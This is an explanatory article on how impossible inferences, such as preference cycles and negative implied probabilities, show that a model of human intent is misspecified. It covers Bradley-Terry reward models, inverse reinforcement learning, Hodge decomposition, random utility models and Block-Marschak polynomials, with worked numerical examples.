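# Impossible Inferences as Evidence That a Model of Human Intent Is Wrong

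## Models of human intent and what counts as an impossible inference

A model of human intent infers what people want from their comparisons, choices or actions. Economists have used such models since at least the 1930s, when they began asking which purchases a consumer with stable preferences could and could not make. AI developers now rely on them to turn human judgments into training signals for language models and robots.

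Nobody can directly observe what a person wants, so every model of human intent assumes some link between wants and behaviour. If that link is wrong, the model can produce an impossible inference, which is a result that the model's own assumptions rule out. For example, the inferred preferences may run in a circle, the model may assign a negative probability to a group of people, or no goal may explain the behaviour. Unlike a plausible estimate, an impossible inference proves that something in the model is false.

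### Comparisons, choices and actions

A reward model is a function, fitted to human preferences, that gives each response or outcome one number. If two answers to a medical question score 2.1 and 0.7, a language model trained against those scores learns to write answers more like the first. The data usually come from people who read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common construction, in which engineers put a layer that outputs a single number on top of a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, and train it to score preferred responses above rejected ones.

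The most common training objective rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the log odds of preferring A to B equal the reward of A minus the reward of B. In terms of probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose A over B about 73% of the time if A's reward is higher by 1. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the probabilities. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on playing strengths. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised the formula in 1952.

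Boltzmann-rational choice covers any number of options. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β × reward), where β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. If a commuter has three routes home with rewards 2, 1 and 0, then at β = 1 the commuter takes them about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. At β = 0 the commuter picks at random, and at large β the commuter almost always takes the best route. With two options and β = 1, the formula is Bradley-Terry again.

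Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that many kinds of behaviour fit this formula once the analyst decides what the person was choosing between. In a comparison, the options are the two items on display, and in a demonstration, they are everything the person could have demonstrated. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot should conclude that whatever it was about to do had a low reward.

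Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, typically a long sequence of actions. If a driver keeps taking a longer road around a school, an IRL algorithm might infer that passing the school has negative reward for the driver. The algorithm needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's reward function determines what they do, so that it can work out the reward function from the behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) list three standard behavioural models in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. All three amount to optimality, with or without noise. In the first, the person acts optimally. In the second, the person is Boltzmann-rational with respect to the long-run value of each action rather than its immediate reward. In the third, maximal causal entropy, the person balances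 getting reward against keeping behaviour as random as possible.

### Misspecification, noise and missing data

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. Fang and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors: rock loses to paper, paper to scissors and scissors to rock, and no assignment of one strength to each option reproduces that pattern. This misspecification is structural, meaning that it lies in the model's form, so more data cannot fix it. Such misspecification is unsurprising because ten responses form 45 pairs, each with its own probability of preference, but a Bradley-Terry model has only nine free parameters to fit them.

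Noise can also produce circular preferences in a small sample. Suppose three responses are equally good and one person judges each of the three pairs effectively by coin toss. Two of the eight possible outcomes are circles, one in each direction, so a quarter of such judges will appear to have circular preferences even though the Bradley-Terry model with equal rewards is exactly right. More data can distinguish this noise from a real rock-paper-scissors pattern. With 1,000 judgments per pair, the majorities may still form a circle, but each will usually lie within about three points of 50%, and the margins will keep shrinking as judgments are added. Under structural misspecification, the margins level off above zero. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports a case of structural misspecification in which language models' pairwise choices violated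 transitivity more than sampling noise could explain, even with the prompt and the order of presentation held fixed.

Lack of data is a different problem. Sometimes the sample is too small. A harder case is what Skalse and Abate call partial identifiability, where several reward functions predict exactly the same behaviour, so even unlimited observation cannot tell them apart. For example, two people may take the same train every morning, one for the speed and the other for the view. Partial identifiability leaves the analyst with too many possible answers, whereas an impossible inference leaves none.

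Models are nearly always misspecified to some degree. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025), in *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, call misspecification the norm in the economic models they study. They also point out a consequence that matters for fitting reward models: different ways of fitting a correct model converge on the same answer and differ only in how efficiently they use the data, but when the model is wrong, they converge on different answers. A model of human intent was probably wrong before anyone tested it, so a contradiction is useful mainly for showing where the model fails and by how much.

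### From assumptions to a contradiction

The reasoning has the same form in every field that uses it. A model's assumptions, A1 to An, together imply some condition C on observable data. If C fails, at least one of the assumptions is false.

Suppose a model assumes that each response has a single reward (A1), that this reward stays the same whatever the response is paired with (A2), and that the log odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference in their rewards (A3). If people prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3 and 3 to 2. Under A1 to A3, these odds multiply to give 7 to 2 for A over C, or about 78%. This is a testable implication, a condition that observable data must meet if the model is true. If people in a large sample prefer A to C only 65% of the time, at least one of the three assumptions is false. This result alone doesn't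 show which one, because the 78% prediction depends on all three.

The theory that people maximise some utility function has to be tested through an observable condition, because a direct test would never end. *General revealed preference theory* (Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya, 2017) explains that an analyst would have to try infinitely many utility functions and find that none explains the choices. It uses the philosopher Karl Popper's example that no number of white swans refutes the statement that a black swan exists somewhere, while a single black swan refutes the statement that all swans are white. A testable implication replaces the unfalsifiable claim that some utility function fits with the falsifiable claim that choices of a certain pattern never occur. For consumer choice, the forbidden pattern is a chain of revealed preferences that leads back to its start, and a computer can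 search for it. *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content* (2014), an earlier paper by the same three economists, showed that everything testable in a theory takes this form, as a list of combinations of observations that must not occur together.

Passing such a test proves much less than failing it, because a condition that must hold if the model is true may also hold under many other models. Bradley-Terry also implies a looser condition, strong stochastic transitivity, which says that if people prefer A to B at least half the time and B to C at least half the time, they must prefer A to C at least as often as the larger of those two shares. In the example above, that means at least 70%. Data showing 72% would pass, but Bradley-Terry would still be false because it requires 78%.

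*Estimating Economic Models with Testable Assumptions* (Liao, 2020) gives exact definitions of refutable and confirmable assumptions, extending those of the econometrician Trevor Breusch. An assumption is refutable if there is some pattern of data that no model satisfying the assumption could generate. It is confirmable if there is some pattern that no model violating the assumption could generate. These are separate properties, and confirmability is a much stronger requirement because it means excluding every rival explanation anyone might construct.

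If A were chosen over C exactly 78% of the time, the data would meet all the Bradley-Terry conditions and some reward would reproduce all three percentages, but it might not be the reward the analyst was after. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that a habitual leaning towards familiar formats or concise answers can fit Bradley-Terry perfectly. The fitted scores then mix this leaning with the judgment people would reach on reflection, and the analyst cannot detect this from the comparisons.

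Whether an assumption is refutable also depends on what the analyst can observe. In Liao's example, a boy and a girl each choose where to spend the evening, and the theory predicts that they choose the same place. An analyst who observes both choices can refute the theory if they differ, but no record of the girl's choices alone can refute it, however long.

### No fit, a value out of range, an absurd value

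An analyst who suspects a model of human intent may be looking at any of three results, and they differ in what they prove.

Sometimes no parameter value fits the data. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) consider a robot that assumes a person is choosing from one set of options and then sees the person choose something outside it. Every reward function gives that choice a probability of zero. They regard this as the easy case because the robot can detect at once that its model is wrong, and they say it should fall back on a safe default behaviour. Skalse and Abate give a similar example, in which an algorithm assumes people always act the same way in the same situation and then observes someone who doesn't. The algorithm's behaviour is then undefined, and their analysis excludes such cases by requiring that the learner never see data that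 is impossible under its model. In Liao's terms, the set of parameter values compatible with the data is empty, and the only possible conclusion is that the data reject the assumption.

In other cases, the formula for a hidden quantity returns a value outside its allowed range. Suppose an analyst assumes that people value a two-dollar prize one unit more than a one-dollar prize, and wants to estimate β from their choices. Over thousands of trials, people choose the one-dollar prize 70% of the time. Solving the Boltzmann formula gives β = ln(0.3/0.7), about −0.85. But the model requires β to be positive, since it describes people who tend to choose the better option. Perhaps someone swapped the labels on the buttons. An analyst can get a negative probability in the same way when solving for the size of a group that nobody can observe.

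An out-of-range value is a failure to fit. The formula came from solving the model's equations, so if their only solution lies outside the permitted range, no permitted value solves them. The value can still be useful, since a β of −0.85 may indicate a reversal, while an empty set gives no such clue.

The remaining possibility is a value that the model allows but common sense rules out. The AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe an observer who believes that a person can take a certain action when in fact the person cannot. Because the person never takes it, the observer may conclude that the person places a high value on not taking it. Suppose someone works in a stuffy office whose window is painted shut, and an observer who doesn't know about the paint records 50 days on which the window stayed closed. If the person were indifferent, 50 closed days in a row would have a probability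 of about one in 10^15. If the person valued a closed window five units more than an open one (with β = 1), the probability would be about 71%, and larger values would fit even better. The observer calculates everything correctly but still infers that the person strongly prefers stuffy air.

Strictly speaking, the estimate is possible, because a reward function may take any value and the model assumes nothing about how much anyone can like a closed window. The estimate conflicts only with what the observer knows about people from elsewhere, which the model doesn't include. An analyst could add that knowledge, for instance by capping the value of a closed window, and any estimate above the cap would then count as out of range. But the cap would be another assumption that might be wrong, since some people do have odd tastes.

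Absurdity is also a matter of degree, which makes it an unreliable sign that a model is wrong. Steinhardt and Evans mention a man who walks to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes he knew it was closed infers that he wanted the walk, which is wrong but hardly absurd. In Freedman and colleagues' example, a shopper notices only the expensive, flashy packet of peanuts and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper, larger packet infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. Such shoppers may well exist. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that even very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

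Whether a result is impossible or merely strange often depends on how much noise the model permits. Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last possible day. Delay makes her slightly worse off, so a perfectly rational agent would do the task on the first day or not at all. Under a model without noise, no reward explains Alice's behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans ran IRL with a model that lets her choose noisily. After she had waited six days, the model gave a very high probability that finishing mattered less to her than the effort of the work. When she finished on day nine, the estimate returned close to its starting value, because heavy noise now accounted for the whole sequence. A version that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate effort and rewards, never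 gave a high probability that Alice did not care. In the first model, noise had explained away a contradiction that would otherwise have been evidence of procrastination.

### Where a circle can show itself

A fitted scalar reward can never rank responses in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, because rewards are numbers. If r(A) is greater than r(B) and r(B) is greater than r(C), then r(A) is greater than r(C). Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, barring ties, no other response can beat the one with the highest score, whereas in a circle every response loses to another. So inspecting a reward model's scores will never reveal a circle, however incoherent the judgments behind them.

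The fitting procedure also doesn't fail visibly. Xing shows that it converges whether or not any reward matches the data, and that, when preferences are weak, the fit is approximately a projection that discards the circular part of the comparisons. Suppose two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A, with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair. By symmetry, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three options the same reward and predicts a 50% split for every pair. Anyone who looks only at the rewards will conclude that people are indifferent, even though there is a clear majority preference in every pair.

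A tally of the three pairs in the data still shows the circle immediately. The residuals, which are the gaps between the observed log odds and those implied by the fitted rewards, show it too. Each residual is about 0.69, all three point the same way round, and they add up to 2.08 around a loop where Bradley-Terry requires a total of zero.

A model that compares two responses directly, estimating the probability that people prefer one to the other without scoring each separately, can also represent circular preferences. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model of this family that represents A over B over C over A by construction. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that reward systems with multiple dimensions still assume transitivity if they combine those dimensions into one score. Early pairwise models require computation that grows with the square of the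 number of responses to rank. It can also be unclear whether a circle in a network's output comes from the people it learned from or from the network's errors.

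## Cycles in pairwise comparisons and the scalar reward

Cycles in the training data are not visible in a fitted reward model, so an analyst has to look for contradictions in the comparisons themselves. The Bradley-Terry model has an exact test for this that requires little more than addition. The test detects every majority cycle, as well as data in which the majorities form a consistent ranking but no reward fits.

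### The cycle-sum condition

Let ℓ(A, B) be the log odds of preferring A to B, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the share of people who prefer A to the share who prefer B. If 80% prefer A and the other 20% prefer B, then ℓ(A, B) = ln 4, about 1.39, and ℓ(B, A) is about −1.39.

A comparison graph has a dot for each response and a line between any two responses that people have compared. Xing proves that when the graph is connected and no pair is unanimous, a Bradley-Terry reward reproduces all the log odds if and only if they add up to zero around every cycle.

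Half of the proof takes one line. If a reward exists, each log odds is a difference of two rewards, so around the loop from A to B to C and back to A:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

Each reward appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The same cancellation happens in a loop of any length.

For the other half, suppose every loop adds up to zero. A reward can then be built as follows:

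1. Pick any response, say D, and give it a reward of 0.
2. For each other response, walk along the lines of the graph to D and add up the log odds on the way. The total is that response's reward.
3. Check that the route makes no difference. If two routes from A to D gave different totals, going out by one and back by the other would make a closed walk with a non-zero total. Any closed walk breaks up into simple loops, so at least one loop would have a non-zero sum, which contradicts the assumption.
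4. Check each pair. One route from A to D goes first to B and then follows B's route, so r(A) = ℓ(A, B) + r(B). That is the Bradley-Terry equation.

Starting from a different response only adds the same constant to every reward. Unanimous pairs must be excluded because if everybody prefers A to B, the log odds are infinite, and no finite difference in reward can match them.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) states the condition in terms of odds. A reward exists when each response can be given a positive number such that the odds of A over B equal A's number divided by B's. The odds around any loop then multiply to 1. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2010) points out that currency markets follow the same rule. If every currency has a single underlying price, a trader who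 changes dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars ends up with the original sum, ignoring fees. If the trader ends up with more, no such set of prices exists.

An analyst doesn't have to check every loop. With ten responses, the 45 pairs and nine free parameters leave only 36 independent conditions. If people have compared every pair, checking the triangles is enough, because any longer loop divides into triangles whose shared sides cancel. Checking triangles may not be enough when some pairs are missing. Suppose two thirds of people prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, and nobody has compared A with C or B with D. There is no triangle to check, but the log-odds around the square sum to 4 ln 2, or about 2.77, instead of zero.

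If the graph of comparisons has no cycles, any log odds will fit some scalar reward, so the comparisons can't show that the reward model is wrong. This happens, for example, when people compare every new response only with one reference answer.

### Data that fit by construction

Pukdee and colleagues describe a way of producing comparisons that always satisfies the condition, which they call positive–negative conditional independence. For a given prompt, the preferred response is a draw from one distribution, p+, and the rejected response is an independent draw from another, p−. "A beats B" then turns up in proportion to p+(A) × p−(B), and "B beats A" in proportion to p+(B) × p−(A). Dividing one by the other gives:

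odds of A over B = [p+(A) / p−(A)] / [p+(B) / p−(B)]

This is a number for A divided by a number for B, so a reward exists, and it equals ln(p+ / p−).

Suppose an engineer takes the preferred answers from a strong model that writes A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and the rejected answers from a weak model that writes them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. The rewards for A, B and C are 0.92, 0 and −0.92, and every cycle sum is zero, even though nobody has judged any of the answers. The sums are zero because of how the engineer assembled the data, and the reward measures only how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write each answer.

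The converse is weaker. If a Bradley-Terry reward exists, some distribution of this kind has the same preferences, but the data may have come from a different one. Independence restricts both how often each pair appears and which response wins, while Bradley-Terry restricts only which response wins. Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating strong violations of independence as a sign that Bradley-Terry may be wrong, for example when someone produced each preferred response by editing the rejected one. This is a fairly weak sign. If each draft appears only beside its own edited version, the comparison graph is a set of separate pairs with no loops, so no cycle sum can fail. The only remaining obstacle would be unanimity, which would arise if the edited version won every time.

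### Majority cycles and stochastic transitivity

In the earlier example, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is a majority cycle, because each response beats the next by a majority. The log odds of each preference are ln 2, so the cycle sum is 3 ln 2. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) also works through this case.

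Suppose that 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C. The majorities agree on the order A, B, C, so a tally of the votes shows no inconsistency. But the odds of A over B and of B over C are both 3 to 2, so under Bradley-Terry the odds of A over C must be 9 to 4, or about 69%. The cycle sum is 0.41 + 0.41 − 0.41 = 0.41 rather than zero, so no reward produces these three percentages.

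A majority cycle always makes the cycle sum non-zero, because all the log odds around the loop have the same sign. The 60% example shows that the sum can also be non-zero without a majority cycle.

Two intermediate conditions help place a dataset between these extremes. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if people prefer A to B at least half the time and B to C at least half the time, they also prefer A to C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity raises the last threshold from half to the larger of the other two shares. The table uses the earlier case, where 70% prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, and varies only the share preferring A to C.

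| Share preferring A to C | Cycle sum | Majority cycle | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Bradley-Terry reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 0 | no | holds | holds | exists |
| 72% | 0.31 | no | holds | holds | none |
| 65% | 0.63 | no | holds | fails | none |
| 45% | 1.45 | yes | fails | fails | none |

Violations of these conditions rule out different families of models. Fang and colleagues explain that strong stochastic transitivity holds in every model where the probability of preference depends on a difference in scores, whatever curve turns the difference into a probability. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A's lead over C is at least as large as either of the other leads, so replacing Bradley-Terry's logistic curve with another won't help at 65%. It could help at 72%, since a curve that levels off sooner would fit all three shares.

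The 60% example only just satisfies strong transitivity, because 60% is at least as large as 60%. But in a score-difference model with a steadily rising curve, A's lead over C would be twice its lead over B, so more than 60% of people would prefer A to C. Only a curve with a flat stretch could fit the example.

Transitivity is also harder to check than the cycle sum when pairs are missing. Suppose people compare A, B, C and D only in a ring, and compare each of them with a fifth response, E, which loses to all four. Every triangle in this graph contains E and has a consistent order, but the ring can still be a majority cycle. By contrast, if the cycle sums of all four triangles are zero, the ring's sum is also zero, because the comparisons with E cancel. Jiang and colleagues prove a general version of this for log odds and note that ordinal transitivity has no equivalent.

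### Splitting the log odds into two parts

A failed test doesn't show how much of the data some reward could still explain. Jiang and colleagues measure this with the Hodge decomposition, a tool from geometry. It treats the log odds as a flow along the lines of the comparison graph and splits the flow into two parts. The first part consists of differences between scores, so some reward reproduces it exactly. The second part is cyclic, meaning that as much flows into each response as flows out of it, and no reward can reproduce any of this part.

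The split is unique. The scores are those whose differences best fit the observed log odds by least squares, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. The two parts are at right angles to each other, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the original log odds. An analyst can therefore calculate what fraction of the log odds is cyclic.

If people compared all pairs equally often, a response's score is the sum of its log odds against the others, divided by the total number of responses. Jiang and colleagues identify this as a form of the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by their overall performance rather than by who beats whom.

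In the two-thirds example, each response's log odds against the other two cancel, so all three responses get a score of zero. All of the log odds are therefore cyclic, and a scalar reward can't represent any of these people's preferences.

In the 60% example, the scores are 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C:

| Pair | Observed log odds | Reward part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.405 | 0.270 | 0.135 |
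| B over C | 0.405 | 0.270 | 0.135 |
| C over A | −0.405 | −0.541 | 0.135 |

The cyclic part is the same on each line and adds up to the cycle sum of 0.405. It accounts for one ninth of the sum of the squared log odds. The reward part ranks the responses in the order that the majorities support, so the contradiction is real but has little effect here.

With more responses, Jiang and colleagues divide the cyclic part again, into circulation around triangles and circulation that appears only around longer loops. In their example, the combined preferences of many gourmets form one cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all the gourmets prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. The inconsistency is local, so a ranking of these six foods would be reliable between the two groups but not within them.

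### What a fit recovers when no reward exists

Engineers rarely run any of these checks before fitting a reward model, and the fit converges anyway. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry training loss equals a constant plus an average, over pairs, of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the real preference probability and the predicted one. This divergence measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another, and each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data. Fitting the reward therefore projects the real preferences onto the set of Bradley-Terry models, selecting the model closest to them on the pairs that people happened to compare.

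For weak preferences, this projection nearly coincides with the reward part of the Hodge decomposition.

At the best fit, every response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. This is why cycles don't show up in the fitted reward. Suppose some people change their minds so that A gains ten wins against B, B gains ten against C, and C gains ten against A. Each response gains ten wins and loses ten, so the totals and the fitted reward stay the same.

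Pukdee and colleagues tested this with synthetic data. They generated a reward for 16 items with a small neural network and simulated two populations. One followed Bradley-Terry exactly. The other included up to 20 three-way cycles per prompt, added without changing any response's total wins. They then trained reward models on between 128 and 131,072 comparisons from each population. With the largest sample, the fitted reward was close to the original in both cases. Its typical error, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.098 without cycles and 0.073 with them. The predicted preference probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points without cycles and 6.6 with them.

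The fit recovered the original reward because the researchers had chosen cycles that did not change the projection. This confirms that the fit returns the projection, but not that the projection is a good summary of what people want. In other cases, the projection can be a bad summary.

### Every majority right, and the ranking wrong

Xing constructs a case in which the majority favours the better response in every pair, but the fitted reward still ranks the responses in the wrong order. Responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the values people would assign after full deliberation. In practice, people notice some differences more easily than others, so the log odds for each pair equal the reward gap multiplied by the attention the pair receives. Perhaps B and C share a format, so a mistake in C stands out, while A is formatted differently and is harder to compare with either.

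At one of the strengths Xing considers, the attention multipliers are 0.4 for A and B, 0.2 for A and C, and 2 for B and C. The resulting log odds are 0.4, 0.4 and 2, so 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C. The majority preferences don't form a cycle, but strong stochastic transitivity fails because the 60% who prefer A to C is less than the 88% who prefer B to C. The cycle sum is 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2.

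If people compare the three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, and the model predicts that only 47% of people prefer A to B. The fit has to match each response's total number of wins, so when all pairs are equally common, the response with more wins gets the higher reward. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 64%, the average of 40% against A and 88% against C. B gets a higher reward than A because it beats C so often, even though most people prefer A to B.

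Xing also solves the case for weak preferences in general. If the log odds are ε, ε and 5ε for some small ε, the fitted rewards are close to 8ε/3 for A and 10ε/3 for B. The reversal therefore doesn't depend on special numbers.

It does depend on which comparisons people make. In the next table, the population is the same and only the comparisons change, with C's reward fixed at 0.

| Comparisons collected | Reward of A | Reward of B | Resulting order |
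|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairs equally often | 0.98 | 1.11 | B, A, C |
| A with B four times as often as the other pairs | 1.16 | 0.93 | A, B, C |
| No comparisons of A with B | 0.40 | 2.00 | B, A, C |
| No comparisons of A with C | 2.40 | 2.00 | A, B, C |
| No comparisons of B with C | 0.40 | 0 | A, then B and C tied |

In the last three rows the graph has no loop, so the model fits its data perfectly and nothing looks wrong. When A and B are never compared, the model predicts that 83% of people would prefer B to A, but 60% actually prefer A. The fitted reward depends partly on which pairs somebody chose to compare, so a developer who treats it as a property of the people will misread it.

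Jiang and colleagues describe the size of the cyclic part as a certificate of reliability for a ranking. That holds for the ranking as a whole, but it gives less assurance about any one pair. The ranking reverses a pair whenever the cyclic part on its line points the same way as the log odds and is larger. If A leads B only narrowly, a small cyclic part is enough to reverse them.

### How much information the reward loses

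For preferences not too far from 50%, Xing derives a simple formula for the cost of forcing cyclic data into a scalar reward:

information lost per comparison ≈ ⅛ × (average squared cyclic part)

The average again weights each pair by how often people compared it. The factor of one eighth comes from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is about one eighth of the squared difference in log odds when both probabilities are near 50%. The loss is in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits.

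In the two-thirds example, the cyclic part is 0.69 on every line, so the formula gives 0.48/8 = 0.060 nats. The exact loss is 0.057. Over 100 comparisons, this makes a typical dataset nearly 300 times as likely under the real preferences as under the best possible reward. The 60% example loses only 0.002 nats per comparison, and the ratio over 100 comparisons is about 1.2, so the contradiction would be hard to detect in a modest sample. For the example with the reversal, which has one strong preference, the formula gives 0.056 against an exact loss of 0.042. The formula seems accurate enough on real data. Xing found it accurate to within about ten percent on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers.

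Dong and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much a scalar reward must lose, without requiring preferences near 50%. For three responses drawn at random, they multiply the squared cycle sum by the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the three pairs, where p is the share preferring one response to the other, and divide by 18. A scalar reward must lose at least the average of this quantity, provided its predictions are no more extreme than the preferences it is fitting. Near 50%, the limit is about 1/72 of the squared cycle sum, which matches Xing's formula for a single triangle whose pairs are equally common.

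The limit applies to the responses a reward model can tell apart, which vary by model. In Dong and colleagues' version of the two-thirds example, two yes-or-no features describe each response. If the network keeps only one feature, it can't tell A from C and must give them the same reward. Two thirds of people prefer A to B and one third prefer C to B, so the merged response ties with B and the cycle disappears. The loss is still 0.057 nats, because the best reward predicts 50% for every pair whether the network keeps one feature or both. With one feature, the loss comes from merging A and C rather than from failing to fit a cycle.

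Richer descriptions reverse this trade-off. Dong and colleagues varied the number of dimensions available to the reward model, using simulated data and three real datasets: Jester (joke ratings), Sushi (sushi rankings) and MT-Bench (judgments of chatbot answers). With more dimensions, the loss from confusing different responses fell and the loss from cycles rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. A developer who switches to a more detailed representation may therefore find more cycles in the same votes.

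## Negative probabilities implied by choices

A Bradley-Terry reward gives each response the same score for everybody, so a non-zero cycle sum may only mean that people disagree. The random utility model allows for disagreement by assuming that each choice follows a transitive ranking drawn from a fixed probability distribution over rankings. The distribution can describe a population in which each person has a settled ranking, or one person whose ranking changes between occasions.

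A random utility model for three options assigns a probability to each of their six possible rankings, and these probabilities add up to one. An analyst can calculate the probabilities from people's choices. If any of them is negative, no distribution over transitive rankings could have produced those choices.

### How strong a circle can be

No Bradley-Terry reward fits the earlier circle of two-thirds majorities (A over B, B over C and C over A), but a random utility model does. Suppose a third of people rank the options A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B. Each person's preferences are consistent, and two of the three groups hold each majority preference.

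The percentages alone are not enough to distinguish the three-group population from a single rater who independently draws one of these three rankings for each comparison. That rater's choices would form a cycle in a third of all runs through the three pairs (8/27 in one direction and 1/27 in the other), whereas no one in the population would choose in a cycle.

Now raise each preference from two thirds to 70%. Any ranking agrees with either one or two of the three preferences, because agreeing with all three would be a circle and agreeing with none would be a circle the other way. Let q be the share of people whose ranking agrees with two. The three percentages add up to 2.1, so:

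2q + (1 − q) = 2.1

This gives q = 1.1, which leaves a probability of −0.1 for everyone else. No population of people with transitive rankings can produce this circle.

In general, the shares around a triangle of three options must add up to between 1 and 2. The total can exceed 2 if the analyst allows some people to have circular preferences, because those people agree with all three preferences. A total of 2.1 requires at least 10% of the population to be like this, so the negative probability also measures how much of the population the model cannot account for.

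A violation can occur without a majority cycle. Suppose 90% prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C and 70% prefer A to C. The majorities agree on the order A, B, C. But only 10% reject each of the first two preferences, so at least 80% must hold both and should therefore prefer A to C, yet only 70% do. The shares preferring A to B, B to C and C to A are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, which again add up to 2.1.

Bradley-Terry is a random utility model. If each response's total is its reward plus an independent random amount from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the probability that one response's total is higher than another's is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability. Data that fit no random utility model therefore fit no Bradley-Terry reward, but data can fit a random utility model without fitting a Bradley-Terry reward. In the earlier table, 70% prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C. All four shares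 for A over C fit a random utility model, but only one fits Bradley-Terry.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* uses the term "random utility model" more narrowly, for models with one score per item and independent noise. The paper's own alternative, a mixture of several Bradley-Terry orderings, is also a random utility model in the wider sense. The mixture often predicted language models' choices better than a single ordering did, but it could not reproduce the 70% circle with any number of orderings.

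### Block-Marschak polynomials

Comparisons of pairs reveal only part of a distribution over rankings. Choices from larger menus reveal more, where a menu is the set of options a person may choose from. Write P(A; ABC) for the share of people who choose A from the menu of A, B and C. If everyone follows a ranking, four quantities describe where A stands:

| Quantity | What it stands for |
|---|---|
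| P(A; ABC) | the probability that A comes first |
| P(A; AB) − P(A; ABC) | the probability of the ranking C, A, B |
| P(A; AC) − P(A; ABC) | the probability of the ranking B, A, C |
| 1 − P(A; AB) − P(A; AC) + P(A; ABC) | the probability that A comes last |

The second line works because the people who choose A from the menu of A and B all rank A above B, and those who also rank A above C are the people who choose A when all three options are available. Subtracting them leaves only the people who rank C first, A second and B third.

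These quantities are Block-Marschak polynomials, named after Block and Marschak (1959) and their paper *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, which appeared in print in 1960. For an option x and a menu D that contains it, the general formula is:

K(x, D) = Σ (−1)^(|E| − |D|) × P(x; E), summed over every menu E that contains all of D

The vertical bars mean the number of options in a menu. K(x, D) is the probability that x is the best option in D and that every option outside D ranks above x. With n options there are n × 2^(n−1) polynomials, which is 12 for three options and 5,120 for ten.

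### Decoys

Suppose A is a long answer to a question, B is a short answer, and C is a long answer with mistakes. People choose A over B 40% of the time. When C is also offered, they choose A 50% of the time. The ranking C, A, B then has a probability of 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1.

The contradiction arises because anyone who picks A from all three answers must rank it above B, so at least 50% of people should pick A when B is the only other option. The next table completes the example, in which 95% prefer A to C and 70% prefer B to C. When all three answers are available, 45% choose B and 5% choose C.

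| Ranking | Calculation | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | P(B; BC) − P(B; ABC) = 0.70 − 0.45 | 0.25 |
| A, C, B | P(C; BC) − P(C; ABC) = 0.30 − 0.05 | 0.25 |
| B, A, C | P(A; AC) − P(A; ABC) = 0.95 − 0.50 | 0.45 |
| B, C, A | P(C; AC) − P(C; ABC) = 0.05 − 0.05 | 0 |
| C, A, B | P(A; AB) − P(A; ABC) = 0.40 − 0.50 | −0.10 |
| C, B, A | P(B; AB) − P(B; ABC) = 0.60 − 0.45 | 0.15 |

The six numbers add up to one, so the total gives no warning that anything is wrong.

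Marketing researchers call this pattern the decoy effect. Adding an option that is clearly worse than A, but not so clearly worse than B, makes people more likely to choose A. Hardly anybody chooses the decoy. Here at least 10% of people must choose B when only A and B are offered and switch to A when C is added, and no fixed ranking of the options allows that switch.

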